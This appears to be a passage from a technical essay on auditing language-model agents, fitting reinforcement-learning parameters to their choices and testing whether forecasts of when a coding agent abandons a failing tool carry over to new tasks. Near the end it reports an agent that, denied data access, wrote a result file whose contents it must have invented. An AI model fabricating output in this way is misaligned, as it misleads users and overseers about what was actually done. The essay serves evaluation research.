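DeepSeek worked in about two rounds out of 150 and switched less than once per run on average. Its next choice is easy to predict, because "shirk again" is nearly always right. The record also contains so few rounds of working that the learning model's estimate for working hardly changes. When the model plays on its own, it eventually tries working, earns more by doing so, and works more and more often. Sohail and colleagues saw this upward drift in the simulations. The simulated player earned 0.54 per round, against 0.36 for the real DeepSeek, because it learned to choose the better option and DeepSeek never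 did.

An auditor who trusted the model comparison would have predicted that the agent would learn from its results, but the agent barely responded to them. A coding agent like this could keep running a broken tool all night when the auditor expected it to stop after a few failures.

The checks gave better results when behaviour was more varied. When the prompt asked DeepSeek to predict the employer's move before choosing, it worked in 39.6% of rounds. A different model won the comparison in this case, and it produced a work rate of 34.2%. The model fitted to GPT-5 reproduced how often GPT-5 worked and how much it earned, but underestimated how often it switched by about ten percentage points. That model could be used to study earnings, but not to predict when an agent will change tools.

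The auditor must also decide how closely the simulated data should match the real data. Sohail and colleagues simulated 2,000 complete data sets per group and accepted a measure if more than 97.5% of the simulated averages lay within 0.05 of the observed one, on a scale from 0 to 1. This works well for behaviour near the middle of the scale. But for DeepSeek's switching rate of 0.4%, a simulated rate of 4% would have passed despite being ten times too high. Abandoning a tool is often a rare event, so the auditor should set the tolerance by what the forecast requires. For the test tool, the auditor could require the simulated agents' median number of failures before switching to be within one of the real agents' median. Other useful measures are the share of runs in which the agent never switches and the chance that it returns once the tool works again. Wang and colleagues' software also simulated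 choices for checking, but their paper does not report how these compared with the real ones.

### Runs are not individuals

In studies of people, researchers often test a parameter's meaning by correlating it with behaviour across individuals, as Sohail and colleagues did. As expected, human participants with a higher weight on the employer's view of them switched more and earned more, and those with a higher learning rate followed the employer's last move more closely. These relationships were weaker and only partly present in the language models, and Sohail and colleagues conclude that the results are "interpretable only for human participants".

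The runs of one language model are repeated measurements of a single subject, because every player in a group ran the same weights with the same prompt. The estimated variation between runs was close to zero for every group. When Sohail and colleagues tried the loose priors they had used for people, the group estimates became unstable. Suppose the true α− differs between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, while each run's estimate has an error of 0.1. Real differences then make up about 1% of the variance in the estimates, so anything that correlates with the estimates is correlating almost entirely with error.

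If an agent gets an unlucky series of results by chance in one run, it may switch more often, and the fitted α− for that run will be higher. Across 200 runs, α− would then predict switching, but only because the auditor calculated both from the same choices. The auditor can avoid this circularity by testing whether α− from the first half of a run predicts switching in the second half. For near-identical runs, the correlation would probably vanish.

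To learn whether a parameter means anything across agents, the auditor has to vary the language model, system prompt or harness and count each combination once. The same applies to measures taken from agent logs. With four comparison agents, a perfect ranking occurs by chance one time in 24, so comparing so few agents can't establish much about what a parameter means. The recovery figures from Zuo and colleagues have a related weakness here, because the simulated players varied as widely as people do.

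### A neural network as a yardstick

To check whether all the rival models miss something, researchers train a flexible neural network to predict the same choices. The network is not built around values or prediction errors, so its accuracy gives a rough estimate of how predictable the choices are.

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues compared models of how 862 people chose among four options with drifting rewards, using about 618,000 choices in all. They trained each model on 80% of the people and tested it on people it had not seen. The best conventional learning model, which included forgetting and a habit term, predicted 60.6% of choices, compared with 25% for guessing. A recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one trial to the next, predicted 68.3%.

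They then replaced parts of the learning model with small networks, to find out which assumption was at fault:

| Model | What it can use | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best learning model | Fixed rules for updating values and habits | 60.6% |
| Flexible update rules | Any rule based on the last reward and the old value | 60.8% |
| Added context | The values of the other options as well | 65.4% |
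| Added memory | A rich memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | Anything in the record | 68.3% |

The second row shows that the usual way of improving a learning model, changing how it updates a value from the last reward, would have gained almost nothing. This includes adding separate learning rates for good and bad news or a curved response to reward. The model lacked memory, whereas people reacted, for example, to whether rewards were rising or falling, and stayed more often with an option whose last reward was an improvement. The conventional model showed the opposite pattern when it played alone, so it also failed the generative check.

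All of this concerns people, but the same weakness seems at least as likely in a language-model agent, because the agent can read its whole history at every step and doesn't have to compress it into one value per option. An agent that responds to three failures in a row, or to seeing the same error message twice, uses information that a single Q value doesn't keep.

The network is a limited benchmark for an audit of ordinary size. Eckstein and colleagues found that its advantage grew with the amount of data, and an audit with 200 runs of 100 choices has only about 3% as many choices as their study. If a small network fails to beat the learning model, it may not have had enough data. The shortage should matter somewhat less for an agent, because near-identical runs are easier to learn than different people. The auditor can train the network on growing shares of the runs and see whether its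 accuracy on new runs is still rising. Scoring choices after failures separately also helps, because a network can predict the agent's routine choices very well and still not predict how it responds to a broken tool.

Xie's simulations with swapped rewards are a reason not to use a network for the forecast, even when it beats the learning model. The network is useful here as a warning that the learning model is missing something, and the places where the network does better suggest what to add.

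### A pass-or-fail list

The table applies these checks to the coding agent. The pass marks are suggestions, because the field has no agreed standard. An auditor should write down the chosen pass marks before fitting any models.

| Check | Pass | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Simulated agents with α− of 0.1 and 0.2 get clearly different estimates, and the real interval is much narrower than the prior | Use longer runs or more failures, or give no value for α− |
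| Habit | The gap between α+ and α− remains after adding a gradual choice trace | Drop the claim of optimism and forecast with the hybrid model |
| Boundary | Raising the limit on β tenfold moves α− by less than the width of its interval | Keep the higher limit, or report β as a lower bound |
| Generative check | Simulated agents leave the failing tool after the same median number of failures, within one, and never leave it about as often | Make no forecast from this model |
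| Individuals | Every correlation uses different agents, each counted once | Remove the correlation |
| Neural network | On new runs, the network predicts choices after failures no better than the learning model, within a margin set beforehand | Look for the missing pattern, add it and repeat the checks |

If recovery fails only because α and β trade off, the auditor can still make a forecast by running every plausible pair of values through the broken-tool scenario and reporting the whole range, which might be as narrow as three to four failures or as wide as three to thirty. A failed generative check is more serious, because a model that can't reproduce what the agent did in the game gives the auditor no basis for predicting what the agent will do with a test tool, however well the model's parameters recover.

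## Testing a forecast on new wordings, settings and tasks

An estimate of α− that passes every check still comes from one game, one prompt and one set of model settings. The deployed coding agent will read different text, may reason for longer, and will run tests instead of playing slot machines. The auditor therefore forecasts the agent's choices under conditions that differ more and more from the original game, to learn how widely the estimate applies.

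### A ladder of forecasts

The auditor fixes the parameters and writes down each forecast before the agent plays under the new conditions. Refitting the model to the new choices would show only that the model can describe them.

| Step | What changes | Baselines to beat | What a success allows the auditor to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out trials, in whole runs | Only the random payoffs, labels and order | "Repeat the last choice"; how often the agent picks each option | The model predicts this agent in this game |
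| New reward probabilities | How often each option pays | The agent's old rate of switching after a failure | The forecast holds when a tool fails more or less often |
| New cover story | The wording, with the same payoffs | The old switching rate; the average comparison agent in the new story | The forecast doesn't depend on one wording |
| Changed model settings | Reasoning effort, temperature or memory | The agent's old behaviour; the average comparison agent at the new settings | The old estimate still applies after this change |
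| A different task | The rules and the kind of feedback | The average comparison agent in the new task; a ranking of agents by their old switching rates | The parameter measures a disposition that appears in more than one task |

The average behavior of the comparison agents is a baseline for the fitted forecast that is easy to forget. If tools in the new story never recover, every agent may switch after two failures, and the auditor would learn nothing specific about the coding agent from a correct forecast of two. The earlier estimates of α−, 0.3 for the comparison agents and 0.1 for the coding agent, predict switches after two and six failures respectively. Suppose the comparison agents do switch after two in the new story. If the coding agent switches after five, the fitted forecast is off by one and the average is off by three, so the fit was useful. If it switches after three, the average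 was the better forecast.

The auditor can check whether a learning model is needed by comparing its forecasts with one based on the coding agent's old switching rate. If the agent left a machine after 8% of its losses in the casinos, the simplest forecast is that it will do the same elsewhere. A learning model should be more accurate because it also uses the results that came before each loss.

The auditor should change one thing at a time, to be able to tell why a forecast failed. The steps run roughly from small changes to large ones, but an agent can pass a later step and fail an earlier one.

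The auditor can calculate the effect of some settings in advance. When the agent answers with a single token, a sampling temperature of T divides the log-odds between two options by T, so a β measured at temperature 1 becomes β/T. At β = 5, an option whose value is 0.2 higher than the other's gets 73% of choices. At temperature 2, β is effectively 2.5 and the share falls to 62%. This calculation doesn't work if the agent reasons before answering, because the temperature then also changes the reasoning.

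### New wordings and new pairings

*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) tested how a small change of wording affects what language models learn. It is the journal version of *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*. In the spring of 2024, Hayes and colleagues ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral through five bandit tasks with two prompts, repeating each combination 30 times for a total of 1,200 runs. All four models are now outdated, but the design is still instructive.

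Each task grouped its slot machines into fixed sets, mostly pairs. In a learning phase of 48 to 60 choices, the model saw the results of every machine in the set, including those it had not chosen. A transfer test then offered every pair of machines without showing any more results. The standard prompt listed the past results, and the comparison prompt also stated how the results in each round compared with one another.

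With the added comparisons, the share of correct choices rose from .746 to .815 in the learning phase but fell from .771 to .734 on the new pairings. The effect varied between models. GPT-4 did not improve in the learning phase, where it was already close to perfect in most tasks, and Llama 2 improved slightly on the new pairings.

Hayes and colleagues explain this by relative value encoding, meaning that the model values a result partly by how it compares with the other results in the same round:

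value of a result = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

The absolute value rescales the result to between 0 and 1, using the range of all results so far. The relative value does the same using only the current round, so with two machines the better result scores 1 and the worse one 0. When ω = 0, the relative value has no effect.

In one task, the eight machines paid between $15 and $36 on average, and single results ranged from about $12 to $39. The $18 machine was paired with a $15 machine, so it nearly always won its round. The $21, $27 and $33 machines were each paired with a machine that paid $3 more, so they nearly always lost. In the transfer test, the $18 machine is paired with each of these three and should lose every time. The table shows how large ω must be for the $18 machine to look better.

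| Choice in the transfer test | Absolute values | The $18 machine looks better if ω exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $18 or $21 | 0.22 and 0.33 | 0.10 |
| $18 or $27 | 0.22 and 0.56 | 0.25 |
| $18 or $33 | 0.22 and 0.78 | 0.36 |

Averaged over tasks and language models, the fitted ω was 0.109 with the standard prompt and 0.257 with the comparison prompt. By this arithmetic, a typical model would slightly prefer an $18 machine to a $21 one with the standard prompt, and to a $27 one with the comparison prompt. With the comparison prompt, every model except GPT-4 did worse than this, strongly preferring the $18 machine to the $33 one. GPT-4 also had trouble in a smaller version with only two pairs, where it chose the $21 machine over the $18 one in just one of 57 runs, although the prompt contained every past result and it only had to compare two averages.

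An auditor who fitted a model only to the learning phase would have had no warning of this. In the original pairs, the better machine is better on both scales, so raising ω only widens the gap between the two values, and a lower β cancels that out. The model would therefore fit held-out choices from the learning phase almost equally well with ω at 0 or at 0.25, and the difference would appear only when the machines were paired differently.

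Hayes and colleagues tested their models on held-out data by fitting 29 runs and predicting the thirtieth. But the 29 runs included transfer choices, so this only tests whether the models can predict another run of the same experiment. It doesn't show that they could forecast transfer choices from the learning phase alone. Hayes and colleagues also measured success against guessing, which is an easy baseline to beat.

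The best-fitting cognitive model changed with the task. Models with relative encoding won most often in four of the five tasks, and models without it won most often in the fifth. The machines in that task paid one point with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 in one pair, and 0.6 and 0.9 in the other. Hayes and colleagues point out that confirmation bias alone can make the 0.4 machine look better than the 0.6 machine. The average fitted learning rates support this, at 0.49 for results that supported the language model's choice and 0.16 for results that counted against it. If the language model always picks the better machine of each pair, the learned value of the 0.4 machine settles at about 0.68, because its wins support the choice. The value of the 0.6 machine settles at about 0.32, because it is rejected and its losses support the choice. The same mistake can therefore come from ω in one task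 and from unequal learning rates in another, so an auditor could easily carry the wrong parameter over to a new task.

Some of the variation between tasks is probably noise. When Hayes and colleagues simulated choices from each of their eight models, the model comparison identified the model that had generated them only 66% of the time. When it was wrong, it nearly always selected a simpler model with the same kind of encoding, so a change in the number of learning rates from task to task is weaker evidence of a real difference than a change in encoding.

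On average, the learning rates hardly changed with the wording. The rate for results that count against the choice, which for a chosen option is α−, averaged 0.155 with the standard prompt and 0.178 with the comparison prompt. If an agent valued a test tool at 0.9 and a shell at 0.5, the test tool's value would fall below the shell's after four straight failures at the first rate and three at the second. This is encouraging, but the reported margins of error imply that the rate had a standard deviation of roughly 0.19 across the 20 combinations of task and language model, so a single agent's rate could still change with the wording. β was less steady, and fell from 17.9 in the learning phase to 11.1 in the transfer test. With the first value, an auditor would expect an agent to choose a machine it values 0.1 above the other 86% of the time, compared with 75% with the second.

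The coding agent has no second result to compare, so it may not show this particular bias. Its auditor should worry more about how easily wording changed the bias. In earlier work by the same researchers, telling language models to estimate each machine's expected payoff before choosing almost eliminated the bias.

### More reasoning before each answer

An instruction to estimate payoffs makes the model reason before it chooses. Many current models reason by default, and the developer can set how much. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, measured how this setting changes fitted parameters. In their game, the player presses one of four buttons and sees red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show it half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, during which up to three buttons may be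 unavailable, and then names the one that favours red. Pressing a button earns nothing, so the researchers can measure how well a player gathers evidence separately from how well it uses that evidence.

Guiomar and colleagues compared people with a wide range of language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, which played at least 1,400 games in each condition. They placed all the players in one space of four variables, although some of these stand for several fitted numbers:

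- Memory describes whether early evidence keeps too much influence or fades too fast.
- Strategy is how strictly choices follow the evidence.
- Choice bias covers preferences for particular buttons, with a separate term for repeating the last press.
- Occlusion awareness is how well the player avoids unavailable buttons.

The fitted model passes the first test. It predicted held-out choices better than a baseline built from each player's own choice frequencies, for all 38 players and conditions. The average gain was 6.29 units of log-probability per game. An average game had nine or ten choices, so the model gave each actual choice nearly twice the probability that the baseline did, on average. A rule that repeats the last button would have been a harder baseline, since several of the weaker language models did just that.

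Eight language models played with both little and extended reasoning. Extended reasoning usually brought their memory closer to the ideal, made their final answers follow the evidence more strictly and made them less likely to repeat a press. It reduced the success lost to poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the success lost to poorly chosen presses by only 3.0 points. The word "aligns" in the paper's title slightly overstates the similarity to people, because the reasoning models still lost more by pressing the wrong buttons (5.1 points) than by drawing the wrong conclusion (2.9), while people lost 1.5 and 5.8 points respectively.

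An auditor who tests an agent at one effort level and deploys it at another could be badly wrong about when its preference will change. Guiomar and colleagues illustrate this with one game played by the open model gpt-oss-20b. The evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then favoured A. The fitted memory switched to favouring A at high effort but still favoured C at the end of the game at low effort. A coding agent with the same weights might similarly stop using a broken test tool promptly at high effort but keep using it at low effort.

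Changing how the agent reasons can also change which learning model fits best. This happened with DeepSeek in the inspection game when it was prompted to predict the employer's move. In that case, there is no old parameter to carry over. Guiomar and colleagues fitted each effort level separately and didn't try to forecast one from the other. They also used a single set of probabilities, and say that other values could change the effect of reasoning.

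### The same people in different games

Psychologists have fitted learning models to people for much longer, and have asked whether one person's parameters stay the same from game to game. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022, *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*) had 291 people aged 8 to 30 each play three learning games in a single session. This study is separate from Eckstein's work with neural networks.

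| Game | How the feedback worked | Average α+ | Average α− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching butterflies to flowers | The right flower paid 70% of the time, the wrong one 30% | 0.22 | Fixed at 0 |
| Finding a coin in one of two boxes | The right box paid 75% of the time, the wrong one never, and they swapped without warning | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Learning which button goes with a picture | The right button always paid, the wrong one never | 0.07 | 0.03 |

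The same people would seem to learn quickly in the coin game and very slowly in the button game. With the usual starting values for the test tool and the shell, an α− of 0.62 predicts a switch after one failure, and an α− of 0.03 predicts one after twenty. This comparison exaggerates the difference in behaviour, because the button game's model had a separate short-term memory component that accounted for some of the fast learning. But the auditor faces the same problem in comparing learning rates whenever two tasks need different models.

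Parameters could still be useful if people kept the same rank from one game to the next, but for α− they didn't. Eckstein and colleagues predicted each person's α− in the button game from the coin game, allowing for age, and found a weak negative relationship (a coefficient of −0.12, just short of statistical significance). α+ carried over slightly between two of the three pairs of games, with coefficients of 0.13 and 0.23, and choice noise carried over a little better, with coefficients of 0.28 and 0.19. No parameter carried over between the coin game and the button game, the least similar pair.

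Poor estimates can hide a real relationship, so Eckstein and colleagues simulated players who kept the same parameters in all three games and analysed them in the same way. In the simulated data, every parameter predicted its counterpart in the other games. Most of the correlations among real people were clearly lower than the simulated ones, so estimation error is unlikely to explain the whole failure.

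A better explanation is that people adapted to the games. People with a higher α− did better in the button game, where a failure always means that the choice was wrong, while people with a lower α− did better in the coin game, where the right box is empty a quarter of the time. In both games, people with a low α− tended to stay with their choice after a loss, so the parameter described the same behaviour each time. But the people who stayed in one game weren't reliably the ones who stayed in the other. The coding agent's auditor has to deal with the same difference, between a tool that has broken for good and one that fails now and then.

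A larger and more recent study by Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, had similar results. It gave five tasks to 548 people. Most parameters recovered very well in simulation, but parameters with similar names were mostly unrelated across tasks, except for those that act like β. The strongest correlation between these β-like parameters was 0.23 in size. It rose to 0.345 when Pike and colleagues estimated both tasks in one model, which allows for error in the individual estimates. Even then, the parameter in one task accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the parameter in the other. Only two of the tasks had learning rates, and one of those gave unreliable estimates, so the study is weak evidence about learning rates.

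Part of the problem is that people's parameters drift even in the same task, as Schurr and colleagues found over twelve weeks. Pike and colleagues retested 115 people after two weeks and found an average reliability of 0.426, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.635 when they estimated the parameters for both sessions together.

The test-retest reliability of the learning rate after losses varies widely between tasks. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* reports 0.63 for a four-armed bandit, and *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* reports 0.53 for repeated plays of a game. But the reliability was −0.27 in the test battery *EMOTICOM* and −0.45 in *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, so people with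 a high learning rate the first time tended to have a low one the second time. Reliability also varies between tasks for measures of exploration. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* found a six-week reliability of 0.30 for directed exploration in the horizon task and about 0.51 in two bandit tasks.

Low reliability also limits comparisons between tasks, because the correlation between two measurements can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the reliabilities are 0.60 and 0.30, two tasks that measure exactly the same disposition will correlate at only about 0.42.

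Language-model agents should give more consistent results than people when retested, because they carry no practice from one run to the next. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, people's sensitivity to reward and punishment nearly tripled between the first session and the one three days later, then levelled off. It is still worth retesting an agent after some weeks, mainly because the provider may have changed the model behind the same name. The failure of fitted parameters to carry over between tasks is more likely than practice effects to affect agents, because an agent that reads the rules and results can adapt to a game as people do.

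### Does the parameter belong to the agent or to the task?

The human results support a serious objection to the whole method. If α− depends this much on the game, it describes only how one player behaves in one game and isn't a trait of the player. Eckstein and colleagues accept much of this objection and conclude that nobody can measure a person's "intrinsic learning rate". Schubert and colleagues found that the asymmetry reversed for the machine Claude had not chosen, which also supports the objection because the parameter changed within a single game.

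The usual reply is that the influence of the context can be part of the model. Eckstein and colleagues propose giving the same people a large set of tasks that combines every feature of interest, such as how random the rewards are and how often the rules change, to find out how each feature changes the parameters. In its simplest form, such a model would be

α− = overall average + effect of the agent + effect of the task + interaction

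The interaction is the effect specific to one agent in one task. If it is small, the auditor can run the comparison agents in both tasks, measure how far their average α− moves, and add that shift to the coding agent's α−. If the interaction is large and the effect of the agent is small, the auditor can learn almost nothing from the original game about how this agent differs from others in the new one. So the dispute is partly about the size of these terms, which researchers can measure.

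In people, the task has a large effect on learning rates. The effect makes sense, because the rates were highest in the game with unannounced swaps, where fast learning helps. This supports the reply. But after the task effect is removed, a person's α− in the coin game doesn't help to predict their α− in the button game. Adding the average shift to a person's coin-game α− would therefore predict no better than assuming that everyone is average. This evidence supports the objection for α−, the parameter that matters most to the coding agent's auditor.

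The results from language models support the reply a little more. Based on the statistics Hayes and colleagues report, the comparison prompt raised ω by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 across the 20 combinations of task and language model. A forecaster who assumed that the wording made no difference would typically have been wrong by about 0.22. Adding the average rise to the forecast cuts this error by about a quarter, to about 0.16, though the reduction would probably be slightly smaller for new combinations.

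Known features of the language model can also explain some parameters. Across 19 open models, Guiomar and colleagues found that the type of training accounted for 59% of the variation in how strictly final answers followed the evidence, while model size accounted for 15%. No combination of training, architecture and size explained more than 22% of the variation in memory. But memory is more relevant to the failing tool, because it determines whether early successes outweigh recent failures.

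The auditor of a language-model agent can also choose, to some extent, what counts as part of the agent and what counts as context. A developer can fix the agent's reasoning effort, system prompt and memory, which isn't possible with a person's brain. If the deployed agent will always run at high effort, the auditor can treat high effort as part of the agent and measure the agent only at that setting. This leaves fewer contexts to model, but the estimate then provides no information about the same model at low effort.

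Agents are also much easier than people to test in the way Eckstein and colleagues propose, since they don't tire or remember earlier games. Four features with two versions each (payoffs, stability of the rewards, wording and reasoning effort) make 16 conditions. At the prices assumed earlier, with 20,000 choices per condition and reasoning in half of them, this costs about $1,340 per agent, or $6,700 for the coding agent and four others. Five agents are enough to show whether a change of wording or effort shifts α− in the same direction for all of them, but too few to estimate the interaction well. The auditor should therefore hold out one condition at a time, forecast the coding agent's choices in it from the other 15, and check whether the forecast predicts those choices better than the average of the other four agents does. If it doesn't, the auditor should measure α− again in each condition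 the agent will meet.

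## Carrying a forecast over to a deployed agent

An auditor can't measure α− in every condition that a deployed agent will meet, and so has to forecast behaviour in some that nobody has tried. Suppose the coding agent's test tool has worked for so long that its value is close to 1. The agent has never needed the shell, which still has its starting value of 0.5. Then the tool breaks for good. Each failure multiplies the tool's value by 1 − α−, so after k failures the value is

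Q = (1 − α−)^k

The shell becomes the more likely choice once Q falls below 0.5. With α− = 0.1, Q is 0.53 after six failures and 0.48 after seven, so the forecast is seven failures. With α− = 0.4, Q is 0.60 after one failure and 0.36 after two, so the forecast is two. Anyone can check such a forecast by breaking the tool and counting how many times it fails before the agent starts to favor the shell.

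### What the forecast assumes

The count can be wrong even if α− is right, because it depends on several other assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | What may be true instead | Failures at α− = 0.1 | Failures at α− = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | | 7 | 2 |
| The agent values the shell at 0.5 | It values the shell at 0.8 | 3 | 1 |
| The agent values the shell at 0.5 | It values the shell at 0.2 | 16 | 4 |
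| A failure counts as a reward of 0 | A failure counts as a loss of 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Habit plays no part | The agent has a strong habit of using the tool (φ = 1.5, β = 5) | 16 | 4 |
| The unused shell keeps its value | The shell loses 10% of its value with every call to the tool | Never | 2 |
| The agent sees its whole history | It sees only the last six results (with α+ equal to α−) | 3 | 2 |

The forecast also assumes that α− is the same in deployment as in the game and does not change between the first failure and the seventh. The ideal player described earlier learns less from each new result, so after 50 successes it would need 51 failures to value the tool below 0.5. Finally, the forecast assumes that the agent has only two options, makes one call at a time, sees each result immediately, and learns nothing from a failure except that the call failed.

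The shell's value is probably the weakest of these assumptions. A starting value of 0.5 is reasonable for an unknown slot machine, but a coding agent has learned from training what a shell can do. If the shell's value could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the forecast is 3 to 16 failures at α− = 0.1 and 1 to 4 at α− = 0.4. These ranges overlap, so the agent with the lower α− could leave the test tool first. The auditor can narrow the range by starting many runs with no history and counting how often the agent calls each tool first. If it calls the test tool first in 88% of runs and β is 5, the test tool's starting value is 0.4 above the shell's, although this doesn't determine either value.

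The agent may also try the shell well before the two values cross, because softmax sometimes picks the lower-valued option. At α− = 0.1 and β = 5, 12% of runs would try the shell after the first failure, 45% by the third and 94% by the seventh. The median is four failures, and it rises to seven if β is 20. At α− = 0.4, the median is two for either β. An auditor should therefore forecast the share of runs that will have switched after each failure, and say whether a single call to the shell counts as a switch.

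Even within one game, a fitted learning rate may not reflect how fast a player adapts to a change. In *Biomechanics do not predict perceptual and cognitive consequences of force augmentation* (2026), people learned which cue predicted which outcome while the rule reversed several times. Wearing an exosuit, a device that assists movement, changed how their accuracy recovered after some reversals but made no detectable difference to their fitted learning rates. The change in recovery was only just significant (p = .029), so the result is a reason for caution but not strong evidence against the method.

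### What the agent reads when a tool fails

In the game, every failure is a 0, but a deployed agent reads an error message, which may show whether it is worth trying again.

Woo and colleagues tested this with a coding agent whose data service refused access. Across six tasks, the agent made an average of 7.7 requests when it ran Qwen3-8B and 3.8 when it ran Qwen3-32B. They then added a note after the failure saying that neither retrying nor changing the arguments would help. With the note, the agent made one request in each of the 12 runs and reported the problem. The weights were the same, so a clear message can change the forecast from seven requests to one. A message can also lead an agent to keep trying. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with faulty tools, Qwen3-8B passed 3% of the runs with temporary faults. It passed 43% when the software added advice to retry wherever the software recognised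 such a fault.

Small differences in wording also matter, at least for some models. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) studied what agents do after a call times out. Retrying may carry out an action twice, so some services accept an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognise a repeated request. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second, unneeded key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called that second key a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. Slot machines don't carry the risk of repeating an action by accident, because a player can't accidentally pay twice for one pull. Where a repeated call could do harm, an agent may sensibly give up on a tool sooner than its α− suggests.

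The failure signal can also be false. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with tools that carry out an action but still report an error. It proposes checking whether the action has taken effect before retrying. An agent that does this will find that some reported failures were successes, and will rightly keep using the tool for longer.

In other cases the agent gets no signal. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) draws on problem reports from 1,774 public projects that offer tools to agents through MCP, a common standard for tool calls. Of the failures used to build its tests, 71% produced an explicit error, 19% a wrong or malformed result, and 10% a late result or none. If the agent mistakes a wrong result for a right one, the tool's value doesn't fall and the agent may never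 stop using it. If the sign of failure arrives five calls late, the agent will make about five more calls than forecast. A user's complaint is harder to count, since one sentence such as "none of yesterday's tests ran" may count as one failure or as twenty.

Some agents may not learn gradually. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a game in which a hidden context determines the right answers. After the context changed, language models in some sessions made one error and then reversed all their choices, even for items they had not yet seen in the new context. Rescorla–Wagner can't produce this reversal, because it changes only the value of the option the player tried. A coding agent that infers "the test server is down" from one error would stop using it after one failure. However, the researchers sorted sessions by accuracy right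 after the first error, which partly explains the fast recovery in the better group, so the study shows that such jumps happen but not how often.

### More than two actions

A bandit player must choose one of the machines, but a deployed agent can also call a third tool, change the arguments or stop. Iannillo and colleagues ran two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three harnesses and recorded what the agent did immediately after each of 1,302 faulty calls.

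| Harness | Called a different tool | Called the same tool | Stopped calling tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench planner | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% |

None of these harnesses has a built-in rule for retrying tools. The planner makes a new list of calls every round, so switching to a different tool is the natural next step. The other two end the run as soon as the model answers without calling a tool. An auditor who measured the models in LangChain would badly underestimate how often they change tools in the planner.

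These agents seemed to give up on a tool much faster than either forecast predicts, but this is only weak evidence against a slow learner. A learner with β = 5 and a tool valued at 1 would call the tool again after the first failure 88% of the time at α− = 0.1, and 62% of the time at α− = 0.4. However, a call to another tool may just be the next step of the task, and the figures for these agents cover only faulty calls, so they don't show how often the agents would have changed tools anyway. The tools also had no long record of success.

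But in 38 of 450 runs with faults, the agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and in one run it did so 12 times in a row. The reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined often gave wrong arguments as the likely cause, and the model tried again with a small change. Such an agent may treat the changed call as a new option that hasn't failed yet, which would make it leave the tool later than forecast. Reasoning can also speed up the switch, as it did for gpt-oss-20b in the button game, so the auditor can't assume in advance whether it will delay the switch or hasten it.

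What the agent does instead of retrying may matter more than when it stops. Without the added note, the coding agent tested by Woo and colleagues wrote a result file in a third to a half of the runs where the service refused access. Since it had no data, it must have invented the contents. A forecast limited to the choice between "tool" and "shell" would not cover this behavior.

### Memory and notes

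Cao and colleagues tested how much memory changes behaviour in psychological tasks. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash through 25 interactive tasks with each of the five memory set-ups described earlier. On the 17 tasks that have a best answer, an agent with some form of memory did better than one without in 149 of 204 comparisons, and worse in 45.

No memory set-up was best on every task. When agents had to learn about risks from experience, those with the full history beat those with the last six records in all 15 matched comparisons, by 10.9 percentage points on average. When agents had to judge whether an item matched one shown a few steps before, those with the last six records beat those with the six most similar records in all 15 comparisons. An auditor who changes the memory set-up between the game and deployment therefore can't tell in advance whether the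 agent will learn better or worse.

Cao and colleagues also used neural networks trained on people's choices to score how human-like the agents' choices were. For DeepSeek and Qwen, 76% to 95% of the improvement under three of the memory set-ups came from more predictable choices, which correspond to a higher β. As the broken-tool forecast shows, a higher β can delay the first switch by several failures even if α− stays the same. Cao and colleagues did not fit learning rates to the agents, so their results don't show whether α− also changes.

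They also compared live play with replay, in which the agent reads a history of choices made by a model of human behaviour and proposes the next one. The proposals differed from the recorded choices about half the time, and the best-scoring memory set-up differed between live play and replay in four of eight combinations of task and language model. This affects how an auditor should test the broken tool. Pasting fifty successful calls into the prompt uses far fewer resources than letting the agent make them, but the agent might never have produced that history itself.

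Many harnesses also save notes from one run for use in the next. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how such notes affect a model's choice between two tools that do the same job. The better tool had worked in 80% to 93% of its last 180 to 365 runs, and the worse one in 50% to 70%. Eleven current models read this record, the result of the previous run and one saved note, then named the tool they would call first. Nobody ran the tools. After a single chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse one in 0.4% of cases when the note was irrelevant, and in 11.6% when it was a lesson the same model had written about that failure.

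With the irrelevant note, the models were slower to leave a tool than the example's α− of 0.4 would suggest. At that rate, one failure lowers a tool's value from 0.87 to 0.52, below a rival's 0.60. A clear record of past results therefore makes the forecast switch later, and a self-written lesson makes it earlier. The effect of the lesson was about 18 percentage points when the record left open whether failures were independent and 4 when it stated that they were. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, carried the chance failure into the next run, but the lesson's effect was below 10 points for the five models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

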